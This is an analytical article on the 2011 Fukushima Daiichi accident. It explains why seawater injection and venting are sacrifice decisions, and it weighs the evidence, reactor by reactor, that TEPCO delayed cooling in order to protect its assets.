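# Reluctance to sacrifice valuable assets during industrial emergencies

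## What seawater injection and venting do to a reactor

On 12 March 2011, a day after an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, its site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, had to decide how to keep cooling an overheating reactor. His crews were using a fire engine to pump fresh water into Unit 1, the oldest of the plant's six reactors, but the tank supplying it was running low. The tsunami had left seawater in a pit beside Unit 3, and the ocean could supply more. But seawater can leave a reactor inoperable, as the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), accepts in its account of the day. According to TEPCO, at about noon Yoshida ordered his staff to prepare to inject seawater, with the approval of the company's president, and at 14:54, with the fresh water nearly gone, he told them to begin. Critics later charged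 that the company had hesitated in order to save its reactor.

Yoshida made a sacrifice decision, which is a choice to destroy or give up something valuable to stop a worse loss. The sacrifice is certain, while the disaster is only likely, and a less destructive remedy may still turn up if there is time (at Fukushima, more fresh water or a working power cable). The thing given up may be something other than a machine, and it may not belong to the person deciding. On the same day, Yoshida's crews were also trying to vent Unit 1, which meant letting steam and gas out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor vessel that holds back radioactive material. Venting and seawater injection depend on each other, but they impose different losses on different people.

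### Why a stopped reactor still needs water

Units 1, 2 and 3 were running when the earthquake struck, and all three shut down automatically. Control rods moved into the cores and absorbed the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. That stops fission, but the radioactive fragments it has already produced still give off heat as they decay. This decay heat shrinks with time but never quite stops, and it will boil away the water around the fuel unless something replaces the water or removes the heat.

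Cooling a reactor after shutdown can take a lot of water. Many boiling water reactors have a pump to replace the water that decay heat boils off, and the American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the accident gives its capacity as 90 to 180 cubic metres an hour, depending on the reactor's power. Fire engines pumped about 80 cubic metres of fresh water towards Unit 1 over some eleven hours before the tank ran out. The comparison is rough, since Unit 1 was a small reactor and its decay heat had been falling since the previous afternoon.

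Once the water level drops below the top of the fuel, the exposed part overheats. Its zirconium-alloy casing reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, and the fuel eventually breaks or melts, which engineers call core damage. The hydrogen can also leak out of the containment, collect under the roof of the reactor building and explode.

The earthquake cut the plant's outside electricity supply. Emergency diesel generators started as designed and ran for about fifty minutes, until the largest wave flooded them, the switchgear and the shoreline pumps that used seawater to carry heat away. Units 1 and 2 also lost battery power, which disabled the gauges and valve controls in the control room. Unit 3 kept battery power until the early hours of 13 March, according to *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), from an inquiry set up by Japan's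 parliament, the National Diet.

A few cooling systems could run without mains power. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which turns the reactor's steam back into water in a tank outside the containment. It happened to be off when the wave arrived, and the operators never got it working properly again. Units 2 and 3 had pumps that ran on the reactor's own steam. Unit 2's lasted about 70 hours, far longer than could reasonably be expected. Unit 3's stopped after about 20 hours, and a larger steam-driven pump then ran for about 14 more. Once these systems had stopped, the operators had only the plant's fire-fighting equipment to cool the reactors.

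Fire pumps can run without getting any water into a reactor if the reactor's pressure is too high. A boiling water reactor operates at about 7 megapascals (MPa), some seventy times atmospheric pressure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts the limit for injecting water with the plant's fire pumps and fire engines at about 0.8 MPa. At 20:07 on 11 March, workers inside the Unit 1 building read a reactor pressure of 6.9 MPa from a local gauge. The IAEA's *Unit 1 Sequence of Events* reports that the diesel fire pump ran continuously from 20:50 that evening, with a maximum pressure of 0.79 MPa, and that no water reached the core.

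Even operators who are willing to ruin a reactor with seawater can't inject it until the pressure in the reactor vessel comes down. They normally lower the pressure by opening safety relief valves, which discharge steam from the vessel into a large pool of water in the lower part of the containment. Those valves need battery power and compressed gas. At Unit 3, the operators took batteries out of cars to power them. At Unit 1, the pressure fell overnight without anyone lowering it. The American Nuclear Society thinks the most likely reason is that the core had already melted and the vessel was leaking, though a valve may have stuck open.

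### What salt does, and why crews add boron

Operators normally keep reactor water very pure so that nothing settles on the fuel. Seawater holds about 35 kilograms of salt per tonne. When decay heat boils it, the salt stays behind and builds up as more seawater is added. Pavel Tsvetkov, a nuclear engineer at Texas A&M University, told Scientific American in *Is Seawater a Last Resort to Cooling Japan's Nuclear Reactors?* that the deposits make the flow of heat out of the fuel unpredictable and that seawater is too corrosive for fuel elements. He guessed that the cores would become completely unusable. He based this on chemistry, since he knew of no one who had run salt water through a reactor for any length of time.

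Two weeks later, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *RST Assessment of Fukushima Daiichi Units* (2011) estimated that the seawater had left enough salt in Unit 1 to fill the bottom of the reactor vessel up to the plate that supports the core. NRC staff thought that salt probably encased the lower fuel and that the flow of water past it was severely restricted, perhaps blocked. They inferred this from temperatures and pressures, since nobody could look inside. On 23 March the plant's crews moved the injection at Unit 1 to a different pipe because the spray nozzles above the core seemed to be clogging with salt, and on 25 March they went back to fresh water. Besides damaging the reactor, seawater cools it less well than fresh water does, and the cooling gets worse the longer the injection continues. That is a reason to prefer fresh water where it is available, whatever the reactor is worth.

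The closest thing to a test of whether salt alone would have ruined these reactors, if the fuel had never melted, came two months later at Hamaoka, another Japanese plant. In May 2011 the government asked its operator, Chubu Electric Power, to shut the plant down as a precaution. According to EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, a pipe cap broke off during the shutdown of Unit 5 and damaged tubes in the condenser, where seawater cools the steam. About 400 tonnes of seawater entered the condenser, and an estimated 5 tonnes reached the reactor vessel. According to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *5 tons of seawater may have entered Hamaoka nuclear reactor* (2011), the company said within days that it would not scrap the reactor, because it could dilute the seawater and remove the salt.

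The damage proved harder to deal with than that suggests. A later news report, *Hamaoka reactor likely wrecked in seawater accident*, describes corroded pumps and control-rod mechanisms, and forty corroded holes in a water tank, some of them through its metal lining. Omura (2025), in *Response to the Seawater Contamination Event at Hamaoka Unit 5*, is more hopeful about the outlying equipment, where maintenance could deal with the minor corrosion. The reactor vessel and the parts inside it are difficult to inspect and mostly difficult to replace, and engineers were still gathering evidence on how they would behave at operating temperature. World Nuclear Association's *Hamaoka 5* lists no application to restart the unit. Salt cannot be blamed for the whole closure, because the government had asked for the shutdown before any seawater got in. Still, this was 5 tonnes of seawater in an undamaged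 reactor whose operator began cleaning up at once, whereas the Fukushima reactors took in seawater on and off for most of two weeks. It seems fair to treat seawater injection as the end of a reactor's working life, although nobody has proved that it must be.

Crews usually add boron to the seawater to reduce the risk of recriticality, a restart of the chain reaction. In a boiling water reactor, water carries off heat and also slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. A core that has boiled dry loses both effects, and pumping water back in restores them. If the heat has meanwhile melted the control rods or shifted the fuel, the chain reaction could start again. Boric acid dissolved in the water makes this much less likely because boron absorbs neutrons strongly.

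Fresh water and seawater both carry a risk of criticality. At Unit 3, the fresh water injected first already contained boron. At Unit 1, seawater began to flow at 19:04 on 12 March, and the crew added boric acid at 20:45. Scientific American's *Will Fukushima Disaster Spell the End for a U.S. Nuclear Revival?* recounts that Yukio Edano, the government's chief spokesman, had told reporters at around eight that evening that boric acid would prevent criticality. But boron too corrodes fuel elements, according to Tsvetkov.

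### What venting releases

All the steam that leaves the reactor vessel through the relief valves ends up in the containment. The pool there condenses it, but without power to cool the pool, the water heats up and the pressure rises. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel raises the pressure further. Unit 1's containment had a design limit of 0.528 MPa. When workers got a pressure gauge working again at 23:50 on 11 March, it read 0.6 MPa, and by 02:30 the pressure had reached 0.84 MPa. If a containment fails at such pressures, workers can't control when or where its contents escape.

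High pressure in the containment also keeps water out of the reactor. The vessel discharges into the containment, so its pressure cannot fall much below the containment's, and 0.84 MPa is more than the fire pumps could push against. Without venting, seawater injection may therefore fail even when everyone has agreed to it. This is why, on 26 March, the NRC team recommended venting whenever it was needed to keep the injection rate up.

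To vent, operators open valves on a pipe that leads from the containment to a tall stack. The preferred route starts above the pool, because gas that has bubbled through water leaves part of its radioactive material behind. A second route starts from the drywell, the upper part of the containment, so the gas doesn't pass through the water. At Unit 1, the crews had to work the valves in high radiation and with no air supply. They opened the first route by about 14:30 on 12 March, and the pressure fell from around 0.75 MPa to 0.58 MPa within twenty minutes.

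Venting released radioactive material, and at 15:29 a monitor near the site boundary read about 1 millisievert an hour, twice the level at which the law required a report to the government. A person standing there for an hour would have received roughly the dose that international guidelines allow a member of the public in a year. Unit 1 exploded seven minutes later, so the explosion did not cause the reading, but the containment was probably already leaking, and some of the dose may have come from the leak.

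Seawater injection sacrifices the owner's reactor to protect the people nearby. Venting does not harm the reactor and makes the containment safer, but people living downwind have to leave or shelter and may breathe in some of what is released. It also damages the operator's reputation, because the company has deliberately released radioactive gas over its neighbours. Japanese practice reflected these drawbacks, and the IAEA describes its philosophy as not venting until it was inevitable. A company that cared only about its equipment would have every reason to vent early and put off the seawater.

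Venting is still a sacrifice decision, because it accepts a guaranteed release to prevent a larger one. Planning the release gives some control over its timing, so residents can leave first. The NRC team also advised against venting in afternoon weather that traps air near the ground.

### The order of events in the three reactors

The table gives the main times from the summary by the National Diet of Japan's commission. "Fresh water" means water from fire engines, not from the reactors' own cooling systems.

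| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core exposure (estimate) | 11 March, about 18:10 | 14 March, about 17:00 | 13 March, about 9:10 |
| Core damage (estimate) | 11 March, about 18:50 | 14 March, about 19:20 | 13 March, about 10:40 |
| First fresh water | 12 March, 5:46 | None listed | 13 March, 9:25 |
| Venting | 12 March, about 14:30 | None listed | 13 March, about 9:20 |
| Seawater | 12 March, 19:04 | 14 March, 19:54 | 13 March, 13:12 |
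| Explosion | 12 March, 15:36 | None listed; containment pool chamber damaged 15 March, about 6:00 | 14 March, 11:01 |

According to the IAEA, the fire crew injected a first load of fresh water into Unit 1 at 04:00, left when radiation rose, and resumed at 05:46. At Unit 2, crews tried to vent by both routes but could not open the valves.

The times for core exposure and core damage come from TEPCO's own analysis with MAAP, a computer program that simulates how a reactor accident unfolds from assumptions about what was working and when. Instruments could not have supplied them. At 21:19 on 11 March, three hours after the fuel in Unit 1 became exposed according to the simulation, workers connected batteries to the water gauge and read a level 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. By 22:00 the reading was 55 centimetres. The IAEA considers such readings doubtful because the gauge compares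 the water level with a column of water in a side pipe, and that water may have boiled away.

If TEPCO's estimates are roughly right, seawater reached all three cores after the damage had begun. The delay was about 24 hours at Unit 1, two and a half hours at Unit 3 and half an hour at Unit 2. Unit 1 was probably worth little or nothing to its owner by the afternoon of 12 March, when Yoshida gave it up. He did not have the estimates, which TEPCO made later.

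## The decisions on seawater at Fukushima Daiichi

Seawater first flowed into Unit 1 at 19:04, more than four hours after Yoshida ordered its injection. The explosion of the reactor building, which wrecked the hoses, explains most of that delay more simply than a wish to save the reactor does. The hours before the order are harder to explain, as is some of the advice that people in Tokyo gave Yoshida about the other two reactors.

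### How seawater reached Unit 1

At 17:12 on 11 March, within two hours of the tsunami, Yoshida told his staff to consider using the fire-fighting pipes and fire engines to pump water into the reactors from outside, according to TEPCO's *The Decision to Inject Seawater*. The diesel fire pump ran all evening without getting any water into the core, then stopped at 01:48 the next morning. The operators changed its battery and refilled its fuel tank but could not restart it, so only the fire engines were left. The staff had thought of seawater early on because the supply was unlimited, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012). They began with fresh water at about 04:00 because a tank stood close to the hose connection and they wanted to start quickly.

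At about noon, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, approved Yoshida's order to prepare for seawater. The crews planned to use three fire engines to draw it from the pit beside Unit 3. The fresh water stopped at 14:53, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Nuke plant manager ignores bosses, pumps in seawater after order to halt*, and Yoshida gave the order to inject seawater a minute later, before the seawater line was ready.

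At 15:18 TEPCO faxed the Cabinet's information centre and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), to say that it would inject seawater as soon as preparations were complete, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*. The reactor building exploded at 15:36.

The explosion injured workers, damaged the hoses and scattered highly radioactive debris. Everyone left the area, and no team went back to inspect it until about 17:20. The crews then cleared debris, collected hoses from fire hydrants around the site and laid a new line. At about 18:05, while they were working, staff at the plant heard over the video link with Tokyo that the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry had ordered seawater injection under the law. The water began to flow an hour later.

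| Period on 12 March | Length | What was happening | Physical cause of delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 04:00 to 12:00 | 8 h | Crews injected fresh water, with an early interruption; nobody had ordered a seawater line | None known |
| 12:00 to 14:54 | 2 h 54 min | Crews injected fresh water and prepared the seawater line | Partly |
| 14:54 to 15:36 | 42 min | No water went in; the seawater line was unfinished | Yes, though an earlier start might have avoided it |
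| 15:36 to about 17:20 | 1 h 44 min | Evacuation, rescue of the injured, safety checks | Yes |
| About 17:20 to 19:04 | 1 h 44 min | Crews cleared debris and laid new hoses | Yes |

Reluctance can explain little of the delay after 15:36. The hoses had burst, so nobody could have pumped seawater through them, and the crews had begun replacing them before they heard of the minister's order.

The delay in the 42 minutes before the explosion also had a physical cause, though better preparation might have removed it. The crews had worked on the first line for more than three and a half hours without finishing it, yet they replaced it in less than two hours, among radioactive debris. The comparison is a little unfair, because by the evening they had already planned the route, and in the early afternoon the reactor was still getting fresh water. Still, it suggests that they could have finished the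 first line sooner. Finishing sooner is unlikely to have helped for long, because the explosion would probably have wrecked a working line too.

If anyone hesitated over Unit 1, it was most likely during the morning. The operators knew that the tank held a limited amount of water. Shimizu's absence can't have been the obstacle. He had been away on business when the earthquake struck and did not reach headquarters until about 09:00, but he had approved venting by telephone in the middle of the night. Yoshida did have other things to deal with, as his crews were struggling to vent the reactor and the prime minister, Naoto Kan, arrived to inspect the plant shortly after 07:00.

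The effect of salt on cooling was reason enough to use up the fresh water first, but it does not explain why nobody laid the seawater line in the meantime. Laying hoses does a reactor no harm, so even a company determined to keep salt out for as long as possible could have had the line ready and left the valve shut. The late start looks more like the result of overwork, or too much faith in the tank, than of a wish to save the reactor.

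### The charge that TEPCO was protecting its assets

While the reactors were still out of control, the Wall Street Journal reported that worries about damaging valuable equipment had delayed the response (Shirouzu, Dvorak and colleagues, 2011, *Bid to 'Protect Assets' Slowed Reactor Fight*). People involved in the effort told the newspaper that TEPCO was reluctant to use seawater because it feared for its long-term investment in the plant.

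Akira Omoto, a former TEPCO executive, was a member of the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, an official advisory body that was helping with the emergency. He said TEPCO "hesitated because it tried to protect its assets". He called the hesitation "understandable" and thought both the company and the government had good reason to hold back, because early on the fuel was still under water and undamaged, and seawater would make the reactor vessel unusable. An unnamed government official was more critical and compared TEPCO to someone who loses a 100-yen coin while trying to pick up a 10-yen coin.

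Omoto's defence is reasonable if water still covers the fuel and there is another way to keep it covered, because pumping in seawater would then destroy a reactor for very little benefit. At Unit 1, the fuel probably wasn't covered after the evening of 11 March, though anyone who trusted the water gauge that night would have thought the reactor worth saving when it was already ruined. At Units 2 and 3, whose steam-driven pumps kept working for a day or more, Omoto's description was accurate for a while. The remarks that Shirouzu and colleagues quote do not make clear which reactor he meant, or how he knew that the company had hesitated.

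TEPCO's first answer stopped short of a denial. Its spokesman, Hiro Hasegawa, told the reporters that the company had been considering the safety of the whole plant and "was trying to judge the appropriate timing to use seawater". His statement did not explain what made one time more appropriate than another. TEPCO was firmer in its 2012 report, where it said there was no hesitation or intentional delay at Unit 1. In a separate account of the decision, it reasoned that cooling was urgent and that, without fresh water, seawater was the only choice left.

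This addresses a narrower criticism than Omoto's. The company could still have put off preparing to use seawater in the hope of never needing it, even though Yoshida turned to seawater when the tank was running out and the president approved it.

The newspaper's chronology was also wrong in ways that made TEPCO look worse. Shirouzu and colleagues wrote that the company considered seawater on the Saturday morning but used it only that evening, after the prime minister ordered it. They did not mention that a fire engine was already pumping fresh water into Unit 1, or that the explosion had wrecked the seawater hoses. They also wrote that seawater injection started at 20:20, the official time then, instead of 19:04. The 15:18 fax shows that TEPCO had committed to using seawater before the explosion and before any government order. TEPCO is not a neutral source, but it sent the fax to two government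 offices that could have contradicted it.

Omoto's remark does not depend on any of these times, so correcting them does not refute it. He knew the company from the inside and, if anything, was making excuses for it. But he was describing other people's motives, and he gave no example of a decision they had delayed.

### The call from the prime minister's office

After seawater injection began, someone tried to stop it. The people involved gave reasons other than saving the reactor, although the attempt is sometimes taken as more evidence that TEPCO was trying to save it.

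On paper, the site superintendent had the authority to plan and carry out emergency measures, while headquarters supplied staff and equipment. The two were in constant contact by video link, and the president used it to confirm important decisions. Asahi Shimbun reported that pumping seawater into a reactor was important enough to need his approval, which Yoshida had.

Nobody had planned for the prime minister's office to play a part. On the afternoon of 11 March, Kan asked TEPCO to send someone to explain the situation at the plant, and it sent Ichiro Takekuro, a senior executive, with three others. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter by the Investigation Committee the government later set up to examine the accident, reports that Takekuro expected to give a briefing and leave but ended up as a go-between. He had little to pass on, because mobile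 phones did not work in the basement crisis centre and his group's main source of information for much of the time was a television. The ministers there also learned of the Unit 1 explosion from television.

At around 18:00 on 12 March, Kan held a meeting about the seawater. He thought he understood nuclear technology better than his ministers did, and he asked detailed questions. Above all, he wanted assurance that seawater would not cause recriticality. According to the Investigation Committee, the officials present either said nothing or gave vague answers, and the ministers came away strongly distrusting them. The meeting broke up so that the experts could prepare a better briefing.

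By then the government had, in a sense, already decided to inject seawater. The minister's order reached the plant at about 18:05, as Kan's meeting was starting. Pumping began at 19:04, and TEPCO told NISA two minutes later, but nobody passed the news on to the prime minister's office, so Kan's advisers were still preparing to discuss whether to start.

At 19:25 Takekuro telephoned headquarters and the plant and told them that Prime Minister Kan had not yet approved injecting seawater. He recommended a pause, for which TEPCO gives two reasons. He thought that going ahead without Kan, who headed the government's emergency response, would damage a relationship the company was going to need. He also expected the pause to be short, because TEPCO only had to explain that recriticality was not a danger. Headquarters understood that Kan was still consulting the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government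 body, and did not see how it could carry on without him. Headquarters and the plant conferred by video and agreed to stop the injection for the time being.

Yoshida took part in that conference and appeared to accept the halt. Guarnieri and Travadel, in *Fukushima*, quote what he later told investigators. He said he might have accepted a thirty-minute stop, but nobody could tell him how long this one would last or promise that the pumping would start again. So he took aside the man in charge of the injection, warned him that he was about to announce a halt for everyone to hear, and told him not to stop the water on any account. He then made the announcement and reported to headquarters that the injection had stopped.

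This account is Yoshida's own, and it favors him. Guarnieri and Travadel, who study industrial risk in Paris, note that he presents himself as seeing clearly while the people who should have been helping got in his way. But he had little to gain by admitting to TEPCO that he had deceived it, and the company also questioned other plant staff before it accepted that the pumping had never stopped.

Headquarters did not learn of this for more than two months, and in the meantime a false version of events became public. In May 2011 TEPCO reported that the injection had started at 19:04, stopped at 19:25 and resumed at 20:20. Kyodo reported, citing government sources, that Kan had ordered the 55-minute halt after the Nuclear Safety Commission warned him about recriticality. On 21 May the government and TEPCO said in a statement that the company had itself decided to stop the injection and had resumed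 it on Kan's instructions. Two days later the opposition leader, Sadakazu Tanigaki, criticised Kan in parliament over his handling of the matter.

The halt they were all arguing about never happened. According to Asahi Shimbun, TEPCO had based its account on memos and the memories of its officials in Tokyo, without checking it with anyone at the plant. It did not question Yoshida until 24 and 25 May. He told the company he wanted to set out the facts, partly because International Atomic Energy Agency investigators had arrived in Japan.

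TEPCO corrected the record on 26 May 2011, saying that the seawater injection had not been interrupted. *TEPCO continued seawater injection at reactor without interruption* (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, 2011), a Kyodo report from that day, quotes the company's vice-president, Sakae Muto, as calling Yoshida's decision to continue "technically reasonable". Muto added that TEPCO was considering punishing Yoshida for keeping quiet about the decision rather than for disobeying.

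The order to stop therefore did not reduce the amount of water pumped into Unit 1, though it might have if Yoshida had obeyed. Takekuro and headquarters said they were worried about recriticality and about acting without the prime minister's approval, not about the value of the reactor. Stopping would also have done little to preserve that value, because the fire engines had already been pumping seawater for 21 minutes and a pause would not have removed the salt.

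After describing Kan's concern about recriticality, Guarnieri and Travadel write that the authorities were also worried about not being able to use the reactor again. They name no one and give no details, and neither TEPCO nor the Investigation Committee mentions such a worry in describing that evening. The claim may well be true, but the worry would have been the government's, and Takekuro did not cite it when he called.

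It was reasonable to ask about recriticality, but it was an odd reason to stop seawater in particular. Fresh water also carries that risk, and the crews had been pumping it into the same reactor since before dawn. They could also add boric acid without stopping the injection, as they did later that evening.

TEPCO later accepted that headquarters had wrongly put outsiders' opinion above the judgement of the man running the emergency response, and that it needed to review who gives the orders. The affair also damaged trust in TEPCO's other records, which Kenji Sumita, an emeritus professor of nuclear engineering at Osaka University, told Asahi Shimbun it would be natural to doubt. That doubt also applies to the chronology TEPCO uses to defend its actions at Unit 1, at least where nobody outside the company can confirm the times.

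### Unit 2 and the word "wasteful"

The clearest evidence that someone at TEPCO wanted to spare a reactor is a recorded exchange about Unit 2 on 13 March. Reuters' *Japan video shows delay in using seawater to cool meltdown reactor* reports that an official at headquarters told Yoshida that using seawater "in a hasty way would be wasteful because materials will be corroded". Yoshida replied that fresh water was not an option and would mean further delay. Under pressure from the government and the press, TEPCO released the recording in August 2012 as part of 150 hours of video, which included conferences between Tokyo and the plant.

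By this time the crews had begun pumping seawater into the other two damaged reactors. According to Reuters, Unit 2 was the only one of the three that managers still hoped to use again.

The official's remark is hard to read as a concern about safety. There were good technical objections to seawater, but he objected to wasting the reactor. He said "we", so he was probably not speaking only for himself.

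It is unclear who the man was. TEPCO altered some of the recordings so that viewers could not identify the speakers, and most of the footage has no sound. Accredited journalists could watch it at the company's head office on weekdays but could not record it. Because the man's rank is unknown, it is difficult to tell whether Yoshida was hearing an instruction from his superiors or just an engineer's opinion.

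The remark had some merit. On 13 March Unit 2's steam-driven pump was still cooling the reactor, and in TEPCO's simulation the fuel stayed covered until about 17:00 the next day. To inject seawater at once, the operators would have had to lower the reactor's pressure, depriving the pump of the steam it ran on. They would have been giving up a cooling system that worked for one that might not. Unit 2 still had value, as Omoto had argued, and there was a case for waiting to inject.

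There was no such case for delaying the preparations, because the pump could have stopped at any moment. Yoshida replied that they could not find enough fresh water in time to avoid using seawater. He did not dispute that seawater would ruin the reactor.

Reuters slightly overstated the significance of the exchange by presenting it as proof that TEPCO had hesitated, contrary to the company's June report. In the summary of that report, TEPCO's flat denial comes at the end of its account of Unit 1, but this conversation was about Unit 2. The official also seems to have lost the argument. Yoshida refused his request for a delay, and nothing in the exchange shows that Yoshida then slowed the work.

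Seawater reached Unit 2 at 19:54 on 14 March, about three hours after the fuel became exposed. A remark made the day before can't be blamed for much of that delay, because there are several other possible reasons for it. Unit 3 had exploded that morning, and Yoshida told journalists the following year that this explosion had affected him the most, because he and his staff thought they were going to die. TEPCO writes that it had extreme difficulty getting water into Unit 2 that evening and could not vent it. The Investigation Committee lists lowering the pressure and injecting water at Unit 2 among the matters on which advice from the prime minister's office influenced what happened at the plant.

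### Why Unit 3 got fresh water first

At Unit 3, the crews began injecting fresh water at 09:25 on 13 March and seawater at 13:12. Some accounts say Yoshida had planned to use seawater from the start but switched to fresh water because of a telephone call from Tokyo. If so, this would be the only case where such advice changed what went into a reactor.

The Investigation Committee's final report largely supports the story. People at the prime minister's office discussed questions such as whether to use seawater and which reactor should get water first. Takekuro and a TEPCO department head then passed on the resulting advice by telephone to headquarters or to Yoshida. The advice usually made little difference because Yoshida had already reached the same conclusion. On several occasions, though, it conflicted with what he and headquarters thought necessary, and they gave it weight. The committee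 lists three examples, including the injection of fresh water into Unit 3.

If Tokyo's advice on fresh water conflicted with Yoshida's own plan, he had presumably planned to use seawater, so the advice likely changed his mind. Officials could also reach him more easily by then, because the government had installed a direct line between the prime minister's office and the plant at 06:20 that morning. According to Yoshida, Kan and his staff used it often.

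In this passage the committee gives neither the time of the advice nor the reason for it, and refers to its earlier interim report for the details. One obvious possible reason is that the advisers wanted to save the reactor. But people in the same office had connected seawater with recriticality the evening before, and someone there may also have known that salt would make the cooling worse. The advisers were from TEPCO but worked in a government building, so even if they wanted to save the reactor, it would be hard to tell whether that wish came from the company or the government.

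The time lost depends on when water could first have gone into the reactor. In the early hours of 13 March, the operators at Unit 3 shut down the larger of its steam-driven pumps. The turbine had slowed below its normal range, and the pump no longer had enough pressure to push water into the reactor. They also feared that the pump would shake itself apart and let steam from the reactor into the room. They planned to open a relief valve to lower the reactor's pressure, then switch to the diesel fire pump.

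The operators could not open the valve. Because its indicator lamp was lit, they had assumed that the battery could also work the valve, which needed only 8.5 watts. It took about an hour for the whole emergency team at the plant to learn that the attempt had failed. TEPCO argues that this delay made no difference, because people were trying other remedies in the meantime and the fire engine was ready by the time the pressure began to fall.

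A vent on the Unit 3 reactor vessel opened at about 09:05, and pure water was then injected, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Outline regarding management of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 3* (2011), published the same day. In the office's *Press Conference by the Chief Cabinet Secretary* (2011), from that afternoon, the government's spokesman calls the vent a safety valve. Until it opened, the pressure would have kept out both fresh water and seawater.

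If Yoshida's crews changed from seawater to fresh water before 09:05, the change delayed the first injection by 20 minutes at most, and perhaps not at all, since the pressure needed time to come down. They may have lost more time around midday. A crew that starts with a limited supply has to change over when it runs out, and if the seawater line isn't ready, the reactor gets no water in the meantime, as had happened at Unit 1 the day before. If the crews had started with seawater, they would not have needed to change over. The times of the two injections alone are not enough to establish how long Unit 3 went without water around midday, so the crews may have lost anything from a few minutes to much longer because of the advice.

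### How strong the evidence is for each reactor

None of the three cases has all the evidence needed to show that concern for the reactor delayed its cooling. That would take evidence that somebody wanted to spare the reactor, that this affected what the crews did, and that the reactor went without water as a result.

| | Did anyone want to spare the reactor? | Did it change what the crews did? | Did it cost cooling time? |
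|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | Probably, according to Omoto and unnamed sources; TEPCO denies any hesitation | Possibly during the morning of 12 March; no sign of it after noon | Perhaps some of the 42 minutes before the explosion |
| Unit 2 | Yes, at least one official at headquarters | No sign of it; Yoshida rejected the argument | Not shown |
| Unit 3 | Possibly; the reason for the advice is uncertain | Very likely, if that was the reason | 20 minutes at most at the start; uncertain around midday |

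The evidence that reluctance to sacrifice the reactor delayed seawater injection at Unit 1 is weak. It consists mainly of Omoto's opinion about his former colleagues, and the longest delays had nothing to do with what anyone wanted. The 19:25 call should not count as evidence of this reluctance.

At Unit 2, there is strong evidence of the motive but almost none that it had any effect. The official's words matter because he spoke during the emergency, before anyone had a reason to defend or attack the company's record. They also make Omoto's account more credible, since at least one person at headquarters was thinking as Omoto described.

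Asset protection is most likely to have made a practical difference at Unit 3, where the evidence for it is moderate. An official inquiry accepted that advice from Tokyo had influenced the use of fresh water, contrary to what the people in charge of the emergency thought necessary. Whether that counts as protecting an asset depends on why the advisers preferred fresh water.

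## The delay in venting

At 00:06 on 12 March, Yoshida ordered his staff to prepare to vent Unit 1, but they did not succeed in venting it until about 14:30. During those fourteen hours, the industry minister ordered TEPCO to vent and the prime minister flew to the plant. TEPCO acknowledged in its 2012 report that critics had accused it of putting off venting because it would release radioactive material. This accusation differs from the one about seawater because venting would not have damaged the reactor.

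### How the vent should have worked

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) describes two vent routes, one from above the pool and one from the drywell. Each has a large and a small valve, both worked by compressed air. The routes then join, and the gas passes through a motor-driven valve and a rupture disk, a plate that bursts at a set pressure, before reaching the stack.

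An air-operated valve needs electricity as well as air, because a small electric valve controls its air supply. Unit 1 had lost both. Workers could turn the motor-driven valve by hand, but at first nobody knew whether they could also turn the air-operated ones. Staff asked contractors and searched the main office building for documents, although it was off limits and aftershocks were continuing. They eventually found a drawing showing a handle on the small valve of the pool route.

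The rupture disk was probably no obstacle at Unit 1. It bursts at about the containment's design limit, which the pressure had already passed when workers first managed to read it.

No manual covered venting without any electricity, according to *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), a review by a Science Council of Japan working group whose findings are not the council's official opinion. The operators had to adapt a severe-accident manual that assumed they had power. The National Diet of Japan's commission found that sections of the manual's diagrams were missing and that the operators were reading it by flashlight.

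It is unclear how early TEPCO's staff began preparing to vent. TEPCO says they saw the possible need immediately after the tsunami and began checking the procedure and the valves. However, drawing on Yoshida's testimony, Travadel (2017) writes in *Decision-Making in Extreme Situations Following the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* that none of the operators had studied the plans in anticipation of venting, and that Yoshida considered it only once he had data confirming excess pressure. The two accounts may describe different amounts of work. Looking up which valves to open takes much less time than devising a way to open them without power, and TEPCO says the procedure for doing so was drafted after Yoshida's order. If so, the crews lost several hours of the evening, when radiation in the building was lower.

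### From the first reading to the announcement

Yoshida was worried before he had a pressure reading. At 21:51, workers who entered the Unit 1 reactor building received 0.8 millisieverts in a short time, and by 23:00 the radiation outside its doors suggested about 300 millisieverts an hour inside. He closed the building at 23:05. At 23:50, a gauge that workers had connected to a small lighting generator showed a containment pressure of 0.6 MPa. The reading made him suspect that the isolation condenser, which he had believed was cooling the reactor, had stopped, and he gave his order sixteen minutes later.

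TEPCO considered a deliberate release too serious for the site superintendent to decide alone. Its president approved venting by telephone between about 01:00 and 01:30. Company executives then asked the prime minister, the industry minister and the regulator, NISA, who agreed around 01:30. Headquarters told the plant to vent after the minister and the company had announced it at 03:00.

The instruction to wait for the announcement probably didn't delay venting at Unit 1, because the crews weren't ready. The detailed chronology in TEPCO's *List of Documents concerning the Response Status at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2012) shows that at 02:24 they were still working out how long a person could spend at the valves. They found that a worker would reach the emergency dose limit of 100 millisieverts in 17 minutes.

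At 02:34 plant staff decided to vent Unit 2 first, because radiation there was low enough for people to reach the valves. At 02:55 they confirmed that Unit 2's steam-driven pump was still running and gave priority back to Unit 1. The change came so late that officials dropped their plan to name Unit 2, and at 03:06 they announced only that venting would take place. TEPCO's initial choice of the reactor that its crews could vent soonest suggests that it was not looking for an excuse to wait.

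### The six hours before the first team left

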